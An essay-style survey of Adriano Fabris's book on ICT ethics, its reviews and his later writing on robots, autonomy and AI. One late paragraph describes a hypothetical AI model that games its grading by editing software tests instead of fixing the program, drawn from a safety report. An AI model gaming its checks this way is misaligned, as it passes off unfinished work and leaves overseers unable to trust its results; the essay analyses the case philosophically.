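# Adriano Fabris's "Ethics of Information and Communication Technologies" (2018)

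## The book and its basic distinctions

*Ethics of Information and Communication Technologies* (2018) is a short book by the Italian philosopher Adriano Fabris on the moral questions raised by information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as computers, smartphones, robots and the internet. Fabris's main claim is that ICTs make up environments in which people now spend much of their lives, and are therefore more than neutral tools that people pick up and put down at will. He thinks people are responsible for these environments even where they do not fully control them.

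Fabris has been full professor of moral philosophy at the University of Pisa since 2001 and also teaches communication ethics there. According to the University of Pisa's *Ricerca*, an overview of his research, he first worked on Martin Heidegger and the theory of interpretation, spent the 1990s largely on modern Jewish thought and the philosophy of religion, and turned to communication and the new media around 2000. From 2006 to 2008, according to the University of Pisa's *Curriculum*, he led the Pisa team in Ethicbots, a European Union project on ethics and robotics, and in 2018 he won the Apel Prize for communication ethics. Several of his latest books, listed in the University of Pisa's profile *Adriano Fabris*, deal with artificial intelligence.

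The book is 84 pages long and belongs to SpringerBriefs, Springer's series of short books. It has three chapters: "Basic Concepts", "The Ethics of Communication Devices" and "The Ethics of Communication Environments". Fabris wrote it for non-specialists and explains only briefly how the technologies work, because his aim, according to his abstract, is to clarify "the correct and good ways for human beings to relate" to them. He starts each topic with a concrete case or dilemma, and most of the cases come from well-known films.

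In the same year, the Rome publisher Carocci brought out a 128-page Italian counterpart, *Etica per le tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione*. The University of Pisa lists it as the Italian translation of the Springer book, but Fabio Fossa (2019), in *Recensione a “Etica per le tecnologie dell’informazione e della comunicazione”*, treats the Italian text as a book that also exists in English. Springer's copyright page doesn't settle which text came first. It originally included a line about a translation "from the English language edition", which makes no sense in an English book, and Fabris's *Erratum* (2018) records the line's removal. The two editions have closely matching structures, since Fossa's account of the Italian goes through the same three chapters in the same order. A review of one is therefore a fair guide to the other's arguments, though not to its wording.

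The book builds on four earlier books Fabris wrote in Italian. In *TeorEtica* (2010) and *RelAzione* (2016) he developed his general theory, an ethics of relation, in which actions are judged by the relations they open or close. He wrote on communication in *Etica della comunicazione* (2014, first edition 2006) and on technology in *Etica delle nuove tecnologie* (2012). Reviewers differ on how much the general theory matters to the 2018 book. Fossa calls the work on ICTs inseparable from it. Veronica Neri (2019), in *Adriano Fabris*, sees a turn away from the primacy of general ethics towards something more concrete. Fossa's reading fits Fabris's later work better, because in a 2021 talk, *Per un'ecologia degli ambienti digitali*, Fabris takes his criterion for good conduct in digital environments directly from the ethics of relation.

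### Technique and technology

Fossa reports that Fabris opens the first chapter with the beginning of Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An ape-man picks up a bone, discovers that he can smash things with it, and soon kills a rival. He throws the bone into the air, and the film cuts to a spacecraft. The bone is Fabris's model of technique. The bone is unchanged, but the ape-man has seen that it could serve as a club and has learned to swing it, so he can now do what his bare hands could not. Technique in this sense includes the tool, the imagination that makes a tool out of an object, and the practical knowledge of how to use it. The English word usually means only the practical knowledge, but Fabris is thinking of the broader Italian *tecnica*.

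Fabris thinks there is a break in development between the bone and the spacecraft, whereas Kubrick's cut from one to the other suggests continuity. Technology begins when people organise techniques into a system whose connected parts work together towards a single end. Fossa's examples are the mechanical clock, the self-driving car, and the factory run on Frederick Taylor's principles, where managers split the work into small timed steps. As such systems have become more efficient, they have tended to need less human intervention or supervision. In the chapter's abstract, Fabris accordingly describes technology as a field of "acts which are largely independent from human actions", where devices interact with their surroundings. Machine learning increases this independence, because the system uses the data it gathers to find more efficient ways of working. (The University of Surrey lists the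 chapter, *Basic Concepts* (2018), under Fabris and Ferrante Neri, while Springer names only Fabris.)

Fabris seems to apply two tests here, whether something is a system and whether it works without people, and a thing can pass one and fail the other. Taylor's factory was a system, but it needed many workers. A hunter's snare, one of the oldest kinds of tool, works with nobody near it. Independence from people therefore comes in degrees and started early, which makes a sharp break hard to defend. Fabris may not need one, though. His argument requires only that, with the most independent devices, asking "how do I use this well?" no longer covers all the moral questions, because the device does much of the acting. Good examples are a self-driving car and HAL 9000, the computer that runs the ship in Kubrick's film and turns on the crew. Fabris does limit this independence, since the criteria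 to which a robot adjusts its behaviour are set by people.

Fabris had written about these ideas before 2018. The first chapter of his earlier book *Etica delle nuove tecnologie* has a section on "Kubrick's ape" and, soon after it, one on the emancipation of technology through "the clock, the factory, the robot".

### Information and communication

To narrow the discussion to ICTs, Fabris next distinguishes information from communication. Information is the transmission of data from a sender to a receiver, a mostly mechanical relation that describes how some machines work. Communication is the ability to create and share a common space among the people who take part, and in the abstract of *Basic Concepts* Fabris calls it "a typically human process". A phone call between two old friends shows the difference. Most of it may be worthless as information, since neither learns anything new, but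 it keeps a common space open between them.

On Fossa's account, Fabris worries that the prominence of ICTs leads people to treat communication and the transmission of information as the same thing. Engineers can measure transmission, break it into parts and reproduce it, but they cannot do this with the lived and shared side of a conversation, so that side tends to be overlooked. In *Digital Culture, the Anthropological Dimension and the Educational Problem*, Fabris (2020) describes how communication is reduced to the transmission of information, information to the sending of data, and data to a string of zeros and ones. He finds the assumptions behind this reduction in Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and in the 2021 talk he associates the transmission view with Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949).

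The engineers claimed less than this. Shannon explicitly set meaning aside because it made no difference to the problem of getting a signal through a noisy channel. It is a mistake to treat an engineering model as a full description of how people talk. Fabris agrees, at least in the 2020 essay, where he says the risk arises when digital processing becomes the standard for all interactions instead of one way of handling communication. Whether that has happened, and how widely, is partly an empirical question, but Fabris treats the answer as obvious to everyone and cites no studies.

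Fabris's definition of communication also does not fit easily with his 2021 talk. If communication is typically human, two connected devices that swap data are only exchanging information. In the talk, however, he counts machines among the communicative agents that help to build the environment people live in. He could say that machines supply the data and human beings use it to create a common space, but then the machines are not communicating in his original sense.

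### Ethics and deontology

Fabris uses "deontology" to mean the duties set out in a professional code, as Italians do when they speak of a doctor's or a journalist's *deontologia*. In English-language philosophy, the word usually names a family of moral theories, Kant's above all, on which some acts are duties whatever their results. Enrico Agostini-Marchese (2018), in *L’éthique à l’épreuve du numérique*, quotes the book's definition, according to which deontology tries to identify "certain precise, clearly stated norms" to guide people when they use devices, especially at work. In *Etica dei social network* (2019), Fabris extends the term slightly to include the rules that users must accept before joining a platform.

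Ethics is the wider field. According to another passage that Agostini-Marchese quotes, it includes both particular requirements of this kind and "the attitudes and customs that develop in our relationships within technological environments". Someone who checks a phone all through dinner breaks no code, but Fabris would still see an ethical question there. In the 2021 talk he connects this with the Greek *ethos*, meaning custom or habit, and says that ethics studies how people live in these environments and must also justify an answer to how they ought to live.

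The reviewer for the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica describes professional codes as dependent on applied ethics, which inspires both codes and laws, and notes that professionals who ignore the codes face sanctions. Showing that a code is good requires reasons from outside it, and Fabris assigns this task to ethics. Agostini-Marchese lists the view that a purely deontological approach is insufficient as one of the book's three basic commitments, and links it to Fabris's view that technologies carry values of their own. On this view, an engineer could follow every rule in the code and still build something that pushes its users towards values nobody has examined.

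### Using, interacting and living

The chapter's last distinction is between three ways of dealing with devices. A person can use a technique, interact with a technology, or live in an environment. Fabris illustrates the step from techniques to technologies with the history of writing, printing and reading, though that history can illustrate all three.

Someone who writes with a pen or reads a printed book is using a technique. Fossa reports that Fabris groups printing with writing because both leave the reader in control of the flow of information. The reader chooses the book, sets the pace and shuts it, and the book keeps no record of any of this. A printing works is also an elaborate organisation of machines and labour, so by the "system" test alone it might count as a technology. Control therefore seems to be the deciding test when the two give different results.

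With an e-book, the reader begins to interact. Reading it produces data that pass into a larger system, where the reader has no real say over them. Fossa mentions Wikipedia pages and YouTube videos as further examples. Unlike a library, the system doesn't require initiative or special skills from people. They only have to be willing to respond, and it keeps prompting them to do so.

This comes close to living in an environment. In the 2020 essay, Fabris gives the example of sharing a post or writing to a WhatsApp group. "I am not just using my device", he writes, because through it he inhabits contexts that add to his offline life and sometimes mix with it. His message may be one of dozens in the group that day, and the conversation continues while he is asleep.

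These three can occur together, so they are not separate periods of history. A person who types that message uses a keyboard, interacts with software that corrects the spelling, and takes part in the life of the group. Fabris grants in 2020 that communication has always been both tool and environment, and in the 2021 talk he notes that novelists opened further worlds to their readers long before computers. He claims that recent technology has made the environment more prominent. The rest of the book follows from this scheme, with communication devices in the second chapter and communication environments in the third.

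### Reviews and later use

At least four reviews appeared, two of each edition. Agostini-Marchese reviewed the English text in French for *Sens public* in July 2018. Écritures numériques' *Enrico Agostini Marchese* lists him as a doctoral candidate in French literature at the University of Montréal. He is the most critical of the four. He welcomes a philosopher's entry into the field but thinks that Fabris's preference for physical presence, and for the human over the machine, cuts the argument short. Neri's English-language review of the English edition, in the Slovenian philosophy journal *Phainomena*, mainly summarises the book. According to the University of Pisa's *Veronica Neri*, she was a researcher there from 2016 to 2019, in the department where Fabris teaches.

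The other two reviews are in Italian and cover the Carocci edition. Fossa's, in *InCircolo* (June 2019), is almost all summary and gives the fullest account of the argument. He took his doctorate in philosophy at Pisa and now works at the Politecnico di Milano. The review in *La Civiltà Cattolica* is shorter and also mostly summary.

The reviewers and journals that discussed the book have fairly close ties to Fabris. He sits on the scientific board of *Phainomena* and directs *Teoria*, where Neri is on the editorial committee. The director of *Sens public* wrote his doctorate under Fabris. Such ties are common in a small field and do not make the reviews wrong. In fact, the sharpest criticism appeared in *Sens public*. But the book has had little scrutiny from readers with no connection to its author. English-language journals of technology ethics seem not to have reviewed it, and Neri's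 appears to be the only review in English.

The later works that clearly build on the book are Fabris's own, including the 2019 article on social networks, the 2020 essay and the 2021 talk. Carlo Crosato's article *Cosa c'è di nuovo nelle nuove tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione* (2022) is about an earlier Fabris book, *Etica delle nuove tecnologie*, which by then had a new edition. Crosato asks whether its 2012 theses still help to interpret the present, and proposes extending them with ideas from intergenerational ethics.

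## Who is responsible for computers and smartphones

Fabris's second chapter covers the computer, the smartphone and the robot. For the first two, he mainly asks who is responsible for their effects on people's lives. His demands on engineers follow from his view that devices are not neutral. If they were, they would only carry out their users' purposes, and users would be responsible for everything.

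### Values built into devices

As Fossa summarises the argument, designers project their values into a device while they plan and build it, knowingly or not, and the device reproduces those values wherever people use it. The reviewer for La Civiltà Cattolica explains that engineers give hardware and software rules about which operations matter most and so come first, and that these rules pass for objective because the machine runs smoothly. In the 2021 talk, Fabris speaks of principles and purposes "embedded" in the mechanism, and cites *Embodying Values in Technology* (2008) by Mary Flanagan, Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum.

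People can build a value into a program without knowing it. A spellchecker (not Fabris's example) shows one way this can happen. If the team uses a word list that contains few surnames from outside Europe, the program will underline the missing names in red on every computer that runs it, although nobody on the team thinks these names are mistakes. The result is closer to a priority than a value, since only some people's names count as normal. A defender of neutrality could reply that users can add their names to the dictionary, but the design still leaves that work to them and not to people called Smith.

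Fabris uses the example of writing software. People now do nearly all their writing with it, so they neglect handwriting, and only a few still take an interest in calligraphy. The software suggests some words and corrects others without being asked, which occasionally causes accidents. Fossa reports the general point that digital technologies turn what people do freely and without structure into a repeatable procedure. Writers must keep adapting to that procedure. Often this works well and even frees them, but sometimes it narrows or distorts what they are doing. Fabris thinks people's relation to these technologies will always have both sides. If people forget the drawbacks, they will end up adjusting their lives to fit the system instead of adjusting the system to fit their lives.

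Fabris's earlier lecture *Kommunikationsethik* (2014) suggests that the value this software carries is efficiency. He argued that if communicating is just transmitting, then communicating well means getting the most result for the least effort and removing delay, redundancy and ambiguity. He called this part of a "dictatorship of procedure". Predictive text fits the description closely, since it saves keystrokes by offering a likely next word. A writer who wants an odd word or a deliberate ambiguity has to reject the suggestion.

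Writing by hand was never very free, though. Children learn letter shapes by drill, spelling has rules, and teachers correct mistakes without being asked. Software now lets one company set the rules for millions of writers and apply them before a sentence is finished. That is enough to make designers answerable, even if the contrast between free human activity and mechanical procedure is too sharp.

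### Developers and their codes

Fossa reports that Fabris gives users an important share of the responsibility but concentrates on the developers and programmers who shape hardware and software. If devices have priorities built into them, a programmer can't answer every complaint by blaming misuse. For example, a programmer who chooses a default setting decides for every user who never opens the settings menu. Since priorities can be built in unnoticed, programmers seem to have a duty to look for them, as well as a duty not to build in harmful ones on purpose.

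Professional associations have written codes of conduct for this kind of work. Fabris credits the codes with offering guidelines that people can share, but says they neither motivate anyone to follow them nor justify, in a systematic and critical way, the values they adopt. Neri reports the same two faults, and adds that the codes do give precise instructions and appeal to the reader's sense of responsibility. The faults are independent, since an engineer may know that the code requires respect for privacy and not care, or may care and still not know why privacy should take priority when it conflicts with, say, fraud detection.

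The complaint about motivation is the weaker of the two. A code backed by sanctions does motivate people, if only through fear for their jobs. Fabris presumably wants them to act from conviction, and in the 2014 lecture he says communication ethics should motivate good conduct as well as justify it. But an engineer unmoved by the code may be just as unmoved by a philosopher's argument for it. The complaint about justification is stronger, because engineers need the reasons behind a code's values when two of those values conflict.

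Programmers also rarely decide alone. Managers thinking about sales or advertising often decide whether autocorrect is on by default or how many notifications an app sends, and a code of ethics for individual professionals may not cover them. Neri lists manufacturers as well as users among those responsible, and "manufacturers" could include whole companies. Neither she nor Fossa reports any discussion of how responsibility is divided within a company.

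### Interaction, integration and the smartphone

Fabris distinguishes interaction from integration to describe how closely people and devices are connected (p. 23, quoted in Agostini-Marchese). In interaction, two things remain separate. One or both may have to adapt, but the relation "does not affect their structure". In integration, two things share structural features without which neither can work, or the working of one is "a condition for the functioning of the other". Fabris adds that integration makes the distinction between human and machine, as two structures with different ways of being, "certainly more difficult to maintain, if not impossible".

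A pacemaker clearly meets the second condition for someone whose heart depends on it. A smartphone does not meet it in the same way, because its owner goes on living when the battery dies. But a dead phone may disrupt the owner's day if the bank sends its login codes to the phone and the employer announces shifts in a group chat. A smartphone is therefore integrated into its owner's way of life, to a greater or lesser degree. Fabris sometimes uses stronger language. According to Fossa, he holds that a complete break is not always possible and may even destroy both sides.

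Fabris describes several effects on the user, and the most general is dislocation. The user is in two places at once, one real and one virtual, and tends to put the virtual one first. A parent who answers work messages at the playground, for example, usually gives work priority. The user faces different demands in each place, regardless of what is happening in the other. Users also experience time differently, because they come to expect speed and grow impatient without it.

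The phone also comes between its user and the surroundings. It gives access to distant people and things but also filters experience, and Fabris thinks direct contact with what is nearby suffers as a result. The phone even mediates people's relation to themselves, since they build an identity on social networks, partly out of selfies. Neri explains the selfie as an attempt to stay within a "pseudo-immediacy". A selfie seems to capture the person directly, here and now, but it depends on a camera, a pose and usually an audience. Fabris's title for this part of the book begins "Impossible Immediacy".

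Fabris asks three things of users. First, they should remain aware that the device mediates their experience and helps shape their attitudes and thoughts. This is difficult because people want devices to work without resistance, and when they do, people hardly notice the mediation. He compares the user to a sorcerer's apprentice, who enjoys the effects of knowledge he has not mastered and discovers his ignorance when something jams. Second, users should prioritize simultaneous demands so that multitasking does not scatter their energy. Third, they should keep the freedom to decide when to suspend the connection. Fabris had already said in 2014 that the freedom to express oneself could, paradoxically, include switching off the computer.

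This is sensible advice, but it fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. The more a phone is integrated into someone's life, in Fabris's sense, the less that person can suspend it. An employee whose shifts are posted only in the group chat needs a different arrangement with the employer more than a stronger will. Fossa also reports that the relation between user and device rests on features designed to promote integration and hide the mediation. If so, asking users to notice what designers have worked to hide puts much of the burden on the wrong people. Fabris's own argument about designers would support asking them to make the mediation more visible and to make it easier to disconnect.

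### Agostini-Marchese's criticism

Agostini-Marchese thinks two unstated assumptions run through the book. He calls the first a "metaphysics of presence", a phrase associated with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Here it means the belief that physical presence is more real than virtual or mediated presence, so that two people have a more authentic conversation face to face than on the phone. The second, an "ontological hierarchy", follows from the first. It is the belief that humans and machines are absolutely different and opposed, and that humans rank first, with machines as their subordinates and competitors.

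Agostini-Marchese leaves aside whether these assumptions are legitimate and looks at their effect on the argument. Fabris repeatedly insists that ICTs are new and need new ways of thinking. His analysis of integration then describes a relation between humans and machines so complex that the distinction between them starts to break down. But Agostini-Marchese says that Fabris, in his philosophical conclusion, falls back on the old oppositions between human and machine and between reality and virtuality. He allows that the book's short length and teaching purpose may have limited Fabris. He would rather ask how humans and machines each arrange social relations differently, without presupposing a dichotomy. He also points to research, by Christian Licoppe and Rich Ling among others, in which physical and mediated relations coexist and strengthen each other.

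The passages he quotes support only part of this. His main evidence comes from page 42, where Fabris says that the smartphone's opportunities come with "the loss of immediacy in our relationships with things". Fabris then mentions a "doubt" that everything mediated is artificial and false, and writes that "it seems" the only authentic relationship can be with ourselves. These sentences are hedged and may describe a temptation that Fabris does not share. His discussion of selfies makes this more likely, because there he argues that even the relation to oneself is no longer immediate.

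The remark about the loss of immediacy has no such hedge, however, and it implies that people once had this immediacy. Fossa, a sympathetic reader, also reports that the phone uses up the space of a relation that is immediate and "in a certain sense authentic", and that users should sometimes disconnect to enjoy the immediacy of "real" relations. In the 2014 lecture, Fabris said that social networks produce more extensive relationships but not more intense or more human ones. So the first charge is largely fair, although the view Fabris clearly holds is that face-to-face relations are better, which is weaker than saying they are more real. The research on coexistence doesn't refute the weaker claim, since friends who text every day may meet more often because of it and still value the meetings more than the texts. But the research does count against the idea that the phone simply uses up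 the space for direct contact.

The second charge has less support. None of the quoted passages ranks humans above machines, and the one on integration says that the distinction is hard or impossible to maintain, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in absolute difference. Agostini-Marchese also quotes a sentence from page 41 as a sign that the smartphone changes both human and machine, but that sentence is about how the phone brings together the functions and contents of various media, not about people.

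Elsewhere Fabris does insist on the difference between humans and machines, for reasons that have little to do with whether humans rank higher. In *Etica delle macchine*, he argues that when we treat machines as similar to us, we turn them into competitors and begin to fear them. He also argued in the 2014 lecture that relations exist only between things that differ, and that a good relation protects that difference while connecting them.

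This thesis may explain better than any hierarchy why the analysis stops where it does. If integration makes human and machine impossible to tell apart, then on Fabris's view there is no longer a relation between them, and so nothing to which an ethics of relation could apply. He therefore needs integration to remain incomplete. Agostini-Marchese is right that Fabris pulls back from his argument at this point, but probably misidentifies the cause.

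### The 2020 essay on digital culture

Fabris does not seem to have answered the review directly. His *Risposte ai miei critici* ("Replies to my critics", 2021) concerns a different book, *Etica e ambiguità*. The 2020 essay on digital culture deals with the same issues, but he does not present it as a reply.

Fabris submitted it in May 2020, after weeks of lockdown in which most relationships had become long-distance. He writes that ICTs kept these relationships going, but people soon realised that they "are not the same as those that are mediated by our bodies". This wording helps him answer the first charge. If bodies mediate, then a face-to-face conversation is mediated too, and he is comparing two kinds of mediation, which doesn't imply that either is less real.

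Fabris supports the difference by claiming that humans are "analogue beings". They take in signals from the world imprecisely and must keep interpreting them, while digital systems break everything down into zeros and ones. Ghilardi (2024), in *Ethics of Digital Technologies*, also calls human nature "inherently analogical rather than digital". The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, since people also communicate in separate words and letters. It also doesn't explain why a video call, which the viewer still has to interpret, should be worse than meeting in person.

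The pandemic is weaker evidence than Fabris suggests. He cites no studies, and the people he describes were shut in and had no choice about how to meet. Their experience is good evidence that calls are a poor replacement for meeting in person. But Agostini-Marchese was writing about physical and mediated relations that exist side by side, and lockdown had removed the physical ones.

On the second charge, the essay mostly restates the position that Agostini-Marchese criticised. Fabris warns that the distinction between humans and machines seems to be vanishing. He objects to "onlife", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for a life in which online and offline run together, and wants people to learn to live in both worlds "while keeping them separate". He does not explain how to do this when, by his own analysis, the smartphone has already integrated them. Massimo De Angelis, who likes Fabris's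 idea of ICTs as an environment and partly accepts the picture of two worlds, sees the difficulty. He writes in *Un’etica o un’ascetica per essere liberi e governare il nuovo mondo?* that the internet aims to make every physical space navigable. The parent at the playground can put the phone away until the children are in bed, but someone following a phone map through a strange city uses both worlds at every step, and it is hard to see what keeping them separate would mean there.

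## Robots and other artificial agents

The robot is the last device in Fabris's second chapter and the hardest to address in his ethics. Computers and smartphones mostly respond to a user, whereas a robot can carry out a task without an operator and adjust to changes around it. Fossa reports that Fabris finds interactivity and autonomy troublesome in all three devices but dominant in the robot, where ideas from science fiction look increasingly apt. With machine learning, a robot can also do things that no programmer specified.

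Robots also communicate, and Fabris explains in what sense in *Problemi etici nell’uso delle ICTs*, the slides for an October 2021 talk at Italy's national research council (CNR). People use these devices to send data, the devices themselves work by sending data, and they open virtual environments. A machine can therefore communicate in the limited sense of transmitting data, and can open a common space for people without sharing in it. An old man who talks to a care robot every evening (not Fabris's example) may enjoy it, but on this view he is alone in the conversation. Fossa reports the practical conclusion that people should look elsewhere for kinds of communication, morality or autonomy that robots are not suited to.

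### Anthropomorphism

Robots encourage anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. Fabris thinks this habit also has a less familiar effect: people come to understand their own traits in terms taken from machines. Someone who is used to calling a computer's storage its "memory" may come to think of remembering as retrieving a file. Fossa reports both ideas from the book. Fabris's essay from the same year, *La filosofia e lo specchio delle macchine*, describes the machine as a mirrored image of ourselves. The machine expresses human activities, thoughts and desires, but the newer "autonomous" technologies also change how people see themselves.

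In his undated essay *Etica delle macchine*, Fabris traces the habit of describing machines in human terms to ordinary language. We say that machines have intelligence, that they choose, even that they show empathy, because adding the right qualification every time would be tiresome. Once we use the same words for humans and machines, either can become the standard for the other. Machines may have to measure up to humans, or people may find in machines a perfection that they themselves lack. Fabris compares this with Ludwig Feuerbach's theory of religion, in which human beings project their own qualities onto God. When people notice that machines are faster and more efficient, they start to see themselves as "imperfect automata", a phrase he takes from Descartes. They become ready either to give up their humanity or to submit to the new technological order in a kind of "voluntary servitude".

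There is good evidence that people project human qualities onto objects. In the 2021 slides, Fabris mentions a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. The shapes looked nothing like people, so movement seems to be enough, and telling someone that a robot is only a machine may do little to prevent this. But Fabris also mentions the roboticist Masahiro Mori's "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when an artificial figure looks almost human. Here, more resemblance brings less sympathy. He also cites a 2018 survey by the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson, in which 37% of respondents supposedly wanted a love affair with Cortana, Alexa or Siri. He gives no details about the respondents or the wording of the question, so the survey is weak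 evidence.

Fabris offers no comparable evidence that people redescribe themselves in machine terms, but Fossa argues that they shouldn't. In *Robot morali?*, Fossa (2020) cites Fabris's mirror essay and applies the idea to machine ethics, the project of building some form of moral judgement into autonomous robots. Engineers who attempt this need a model of moral experience that a computer can run, so they leave out whatever can't be programmed, such as free will and the interpretation of values. Some researchers then treat the model as the scientific account of morality in general, and expect it to correct moral philosophy or succeed where philosophy failed.

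Fossa thinks this is circular. The engineers made the model by selecting part of human morality, so the model can't be used to show that the rest doesn't exist. He accepts that programming a moral theory is a useful way to test its consistency. His argument seems right, though it rules out only one reason for seeing human beings as machines. Psychologists could still find, on independent grounds, that machine vocabulary describes some human abilities quite well.

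### Full and relative autonomy

To counter anthropomorphism, Fabris distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. In Fossa's summary, full autonomy is the capacity to define criteria, norms, values and meanings and to act on them, while relative autonomy is the capacity to adjust behaviour to those already in place. Robots have only relative autonomy, however independent they look, because the people who imagine, design and build them determine their values, explicitly or not.

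A robot that carries medicines around a hospital (again not Fabris's example) may learn that the corridor by the kitchens is crowded at noon and take another route without anyone telling it to. It may slow down near patients, and even weigh a late delivery against the risk of bumping into someone. But the hospital and the manufacturer decided that patients' safety matters, and roughly how much. The robot cannot decide that punctuality matters more and reorganise its rounds accordingly.

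The distinction lets Fabris build ethics into a robot without calling the robot a moral person. Fossa reports that Fabris wants ethics to be part of the logic by which a robot operates autonomously. This requires only relative autonomy, because a speed limit near patients, for example, is one more criterion for the robot to follow. Fabris denies that the robot chose it, so credit for the robot's gentleness belongs to whoever set the limit.

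In the film with which Fabris opens the book, the computer HAL 9000 kills the astronauts it is supposed to serve. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, attributes this to conflicting criteria. HAL's makers built it to process information accurately, its superiors ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and it broke down trying to do both. On that account, HAL's behavior does not show that it had full autonomy, because it was just as dangerous with only relative autonomy.

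Children take their values from their parents, their teachers and the language they grow up speaking, so if full autonomy required inventing values from nothing, people would lack it too. Fabris presumably means that people can examine the values they inherited and keep or reject them. A robot would then need the same ability to be fully autonomous, and the definition doesn't settle whether all robots must lack it or only today's do.

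### Fabris's later writing and talks

Fabris does not use the distinction in *Etica delle macchine*. He writes simply of the "growing autonomy" of devices, which in many cases escape our control and frighten us. He also says that people need to establish what is good and what isn't, both in their own actions and in those of machines, though he insists that humans and machines are not the same.

The 2021 slides refine the idea of relative autonomy using two similar Italian verbs. Fabris writes that many devices can regulate their own processes (*autoregolare*) by "learning" (his quotation marks) from their surroundings, but they can't set the rules for those processes (*autoregolamentare*). He adds that following a procedure is different from choosing to follow it. This improves on the 2018 definition because it focuses on whether the agent could have declined its values rather than on where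 they came from. A nurse who follows the hospital's hygiene rules didn't write them either, but she can object or refuse, and when she complies she has in some sense chosen to. The distinction therefore answers the worry about inherited values fairly well.

In the same slides Fabris lists, without arguing for or against them, several proposals for treating devices more like people, including punishing them, granting them rights as "electronic persons", and educating them. He links punishment to a proposal that Mady Delvaux brought to the European Parliament. He concludes that humans will have a right relation with machines only if they think of machines as machines and of human beings as human beings. This is nearly empty as an argument, since the people who propose electronic personality disagree with him about what some machines are. But it does show that in 2021 he still wanted to keep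 the distinction between humans and machines.

Ambriola and Fabris (2024), in *Per un'etica dell'intelligenza artificiale nei sistemi socio-tecnologici*, extend the discussion to generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in a dialogue between a computer scientist and a philosopher. They ask how artificial intelligence relates to common sense, in what sense machines can have a "consciousness", and what "training" means for a generative system (the quotation marks are from their abstract). They pay particular attention to how the technology affects people and their life together. Training complicates the 2018 distinction because developers write few of a generative system's rules directly. They give it examples and reward some answers over others, so it is less obvious what counts as a criterion that someone has set.

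Fabris's boldest wording appears in *Etica e intelligenza artificiale*, his 2026 slides for the conference of GARR, Italy's research and education network. He writes that for the first time we are dealing with entities that act with a certain degree of autonomy, and that they can "therefore" be considered moral subjects, adding the English term "Artificial Moral Agents" in brackets. Read alone, this seems to reverse his 2018 view that the limited autonomy of robots was a reason to keep them apart from moral agents in the full sense.

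The other slides suggest that Fabris has changed his wording more than his position. He lists "action" and "ethics" among the words that people once used only for human beings, and says such words narrow in meaning as people apply them to more things. "Moral subject" may have narrowed in the same way, to mean something whose conduct people can assess. He also assigns "training" to machines and "education" to human beings, whereas the 2021 slides referred to the "education or training" of artificial agents. He ends by leaving it to human intelligence alone to choose whether machines should work beside people or replace them. The "therefore" is still hard to defend, because on the 2018 view a degree of autonomy is no reason to call anything a moral subject in the ordinary sense. Slides are terse, though, and he may have qualified the sentence when he spoke.

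His emphasis has changed more clearly. The 2026 slides describe an ethics built into AI software, an ethics of the interaction between people and artificial agents, and an ethics of the interactions among people, artificial entities and the environment in general. Their practical problems are, respectively, training machines, educating people, and agreeing on universal principles to regulate these relations. Fabris calls the first "ethics in AI", where "in" refers to the design of the machine. In the 2018 book, as Fossa reports it, ethics "in" the virtual meant good practice by the people inside a digital environment. The interest in universal principles also has a political motive, since *È utile l'etica per l'intelligenza artificiale?*, the abstract for the GARR talk, presents it as a response to a worldwide trend towards deregulation.

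### Fossa's artificial moral agents

Fossa had already given the term "artificial moral agent" a stricter meaning. Fossa (2020), in *Etica funzionale*, starts from a graph in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rank agents by autonomy and sensitivity to values. The safety catch on a gun is at the bottom, human beings are at the top, and the machines researchers hope to build are somewhere in between. Fossa objects to placing humans and machines on one scale. Human beings act on values and also work out what those values should be, and in human life the two always go together. An artificial moral agent only acts on values. Even a machine that can compare courses of action against moral parameters, and report how it did so, takes the parameters as given.

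He calls this condition "full heteronomy". In Kant's ethics, heteronomy means taking one's principles from outside instead of from one's own reason. Fossa argues that no human being can be completely heteronomous. A soldier who obeys an order must understand it and apply it to the situation, and could refuse, which is why "I was only following orders" is a poor excuse. A machine really does only follow orders. Fossa thinks people want exactly this blind conformity to given values from a machine, although it is a fault in a person.

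Fossa holds nearly the same view as Fabris but calls it "full heteronomy" instead of "relative autonomy". Fossa's term is probably safer. "Relative" and "full" sound like different amounts of one thing, so a reader may expect relative autonomy to grow into full autonomy as machines improve. The 2026 slides invite this reading by moving from "a certain degree of autonomy" to "moral subjects", a step that "full heteronomy" would not suggest.

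Fossa also considers whether machine learning undermines his view, since a learning system might seem to draw its values from the data by itself. He replies that it draws out statistical regularities, which count as values only when people approve them. Suppose a system trained to recommend mortgages turns out to discriminate by skin colour. The bank should check the data rather than reconsider whether discrimination is wrong. The example shows that people do not treat a machine's output as an authority on values. It doesn't show that no machine could ever examine its values. Fossa reaches that stronger conclusion partly by defining artificial moral agency as conformity to values set elsewhere.

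A good test of Fabris and Fossa's distinction, which neither of them discusses, is an AI model that games its grading in training by pursuing a good score without doing the task properly. A section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's model for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Suppose that a model rewarded for passing software tests learns to edit the tests instead of fixing the program. Full autonomy doesn't fit, because the model need not have examined the developers' standard and adopted another. Relative autonomy fits only if the criterion is the grade itself, to which the model did adjust. If the criterion is what the developers wanted the grade to measure, the behaviour fits neither kind. The distinction still explains why the developers are entitled to call this gaming, since they judge the behaviour by a standard that their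 grading failed to capture. But it doesn't fully describe what steers a trained system, because training can produce a working criterion that nobody set or chose.

### Relational ethics

Fabris and Fossa both decide what a machine is before they ask how people should treat it. Some philosophers reverse the order. Fossa cites Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel among those seeking other ways to pose the question, and their approach is often called relational ethics. On this view, people find themselves responding to something before they establish whether it is conscious or sets its own values, and its moral standing depends on that relationship. The approach draws on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the "face" of another is an event in which someone confronts me and calls for an answer. If a face is an event rather than a property, the other in a conversation could in principle be a machine.

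The approach has some advantages over Fabris's. Nobody can inspect another mind directly, so in daily life people respond first and theorise later, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did with moving triangles. It also casts doubt on the legal division between persons and things, which goes back to the Roman jurist Gaius. A robot that answers questions and acts by itself is unlike most things, even if it is not a person.

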